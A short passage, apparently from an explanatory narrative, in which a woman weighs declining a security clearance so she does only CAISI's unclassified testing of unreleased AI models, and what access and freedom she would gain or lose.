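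She could keep more distance from the military by declining the clearance and doing only CAISI's unclassified tests. She would lose access to the secret questions and some of the meetings, but could still test unreleased models and warn the companies that made them. She could also describe her work more freely later, although the companies' confidentiality terms would still apply. CAISI could still send her scores to the CDAO.
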